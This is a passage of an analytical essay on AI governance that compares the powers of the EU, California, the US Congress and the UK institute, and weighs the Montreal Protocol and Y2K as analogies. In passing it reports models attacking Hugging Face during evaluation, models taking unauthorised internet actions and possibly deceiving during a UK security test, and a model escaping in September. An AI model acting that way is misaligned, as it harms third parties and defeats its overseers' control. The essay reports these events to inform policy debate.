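The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI models among the authorities compared here. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American states have narrower powers, and the bodies with the most technical expertise generally have none.

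| Authority | What it may compel | What it may only request |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, from August 2026 | Documents, access to test a model, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market | A company's signature on the code of practice, one way of showing that it obeys the Act |
| California, under SB 53 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, and reports of critical incidents | A delay to a release |
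| US Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Safety measures, until it passes a law requiring them |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing under its voluntary agreements | Access to models for testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing, as it began without legal powers | Access to models for testing |
| UN scientific panel on AI and the AI summits | Nothing | Information and joint declarations |

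Even the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated. California's law covers slightly more of what happens inside a company, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that earns billions of dollars a quarter.

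The United States government could do much more than it does. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR could not publish. Congress would not need a new law to do this.

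Although the British institute has no legal power to order companies to fix problems, it can still find dangers and tell the public about them. In early August 2026, Liu reports, it announced that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine security test, and had behaved in ways that might have been deceptive.

### Is each side waiting for the other?

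Companies and governments rely on each other, and the companies say so openly. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. In September, Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026) concedes in *The AI policy window is open* that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

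Governments depend on AI companies mainly for knowledge, since most of what they know about the models and their dangers comes from the firms that build them. The companies also shaped the laws. California, New York and the EU require developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic notes that its own voluntary policy, and similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped to inform those rules. When the rules came in, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its existing practices fitted them. People who are reassured by a law requiring a safety plan may not realise that the company decides most of what goes into it.

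AI companies say publicly that governments are too slow. Anthropic complained in February that the political climate had turned against regulation and that safety had made little progress in Washington. The companies continue to build while asking for restraint that they doubt will come soon. If either side assumes that the other has the risk under control, it is government officials, and the evidence for that is mostly second-hand.

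The dependence is not complete, either. OpenAI paused without waiting for a law, and the British institute did not rely on the companies' claims about what their models would do. In September, Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills awaiting the governor's decision. One would set up a way to approve independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would require AI auditors to register and be independent. Both would make governments less reliant on companies' own testing. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, but changed its mind because its models had recently become much more capable.

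The companies' requests also have limits that suit them. Lehane wants the federal rules to leave start-ups alone and to avoid driving innovation overseas. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, though getting them to agree might be difficult. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards adequate before exceeding agreed limits. The first test would be how well people can monitor a model. Whether the proposal would ever stop a company depends on where the limit is and how a company passes the test, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal left both open.

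On this reading, nobody with enough power to manage AI risk is doing so. Each company can stop only its own work. The EU can keep a model off its own market but cannot halt training in California. The American government could restrain the leading American companies but has mostly chosen not to.

### Do societies respond as the danger becomes visible?

The more hopeful view is that institutions that look passive will act once a danger becomes obvious. Matthew Barnett argued for this in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He thought many stories of AI disaster wrongly assume society will ignore the problem until it is too late. He expected concern to grow as AI became more capable, and substantial regulation to follow even without a special effort by people already worried about AI. He thought those people should focus instead on making sure the regulation was well designed.

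Three years later, Barnett's forecast about concern looks right, and his forecast about regulation looks half right. The public has become very worried, and the EU, California and New York have all introduced rules for the most powerful models. But his main example of the coming response was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. Barnett had described a society that reacts more strongly as AI improves, but the US federal response weakened for more than a year while AI improved rapidly, so a change of government can reverse a response.

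The events of summer 2026 fit his view better. The attack on Hugging Face led to a pause, new monitoring, calls for binding rules and support for bills that OpenAI had not previously backed. People who had expected everyone to ignore the danger were at least partly wrong. But the response may still have been too small, since another model escaped in September.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations change more slowly than technology does. Factories, for example, took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. If AI follows the same course, institutions will have time to adapt.

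They also argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of newer methods. Of about 50 listed uses of software to make predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue. Regulators can also react after a failure. When automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, they introduced new automatic trading halts.

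Their argument depends on the claim that the risks of AI come mainly from using it, not from developing it. The attack on Hugging Face counts against that claim, because the models did real damage to another company before they were released, and the harm didn't depend on institutions such as hospitals, banks or regulators adopting them. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt AI, because they write much of their own software, face few outside rules about how they do it, and profit directly from any gain in speed.

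METR's findings can support either side. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, a law that takes three years to pass will arrive after six years' worth of progress at the old rate. Cotra calculates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive, since their labour is only one of several things that determine how fast models improve. But METR measured well-specified tasks, which Narayanan and Kapoor have long warned are a poor guide to real-world usefulness. They would also object to restrictions designed for superintelligence, because they think these would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The disagreement therefore depends on whether faster research inside a few companies can produce dangerous systems before AI has spread through the rest of the economy. The events of 2026 make that more plausible than it was when Narayanan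 and Kapoor wrote.

### Two dangers that people did fix

People who assumed in the 1980s that the authorities would save the ozone layer were largely right. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later agreements turned this into a complete ban. Scientists who assessed the ozone layer for the United Nations in 2022 expected it to recover over Antarctica by about 2066.

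The Montreal Protocol dealt with the same difficulty that Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping its promise. A chemical company that gave up CFCs on its own would have lost business to its rivals. The treaty bound producers in all member countries and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join became expensive. It also gave poorer countries money to switch. One helpful similarity is that a small number of companies make the most advanced AI, just as a small number made CFCs. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, whereas companies that want to build superintelligence have no safe substitute for it.

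The year 2000 problem is another case where people who stayed calm proved right because others were worried enough to act. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers around the world spent years finding and repairing the faults, at a cost usually put at hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong on 1 January. The faults they missed could do real harm. One led a hospital laboratory in Sheffield to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

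Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, which prepared late and spent much less, also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Those countries may also have benefited from repairs that software makers had already sent to all their customers. Either way, the problem was one that ordinary institutions could handle well. It had a known deadline and a known repair, programmers could test their work by setting a computer's clock forward, and each firm had its own reason to act, since its payroll would fail if it did not. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it, and engineers cannot rehearse losing control of a superintelligence by setting a clock forward.
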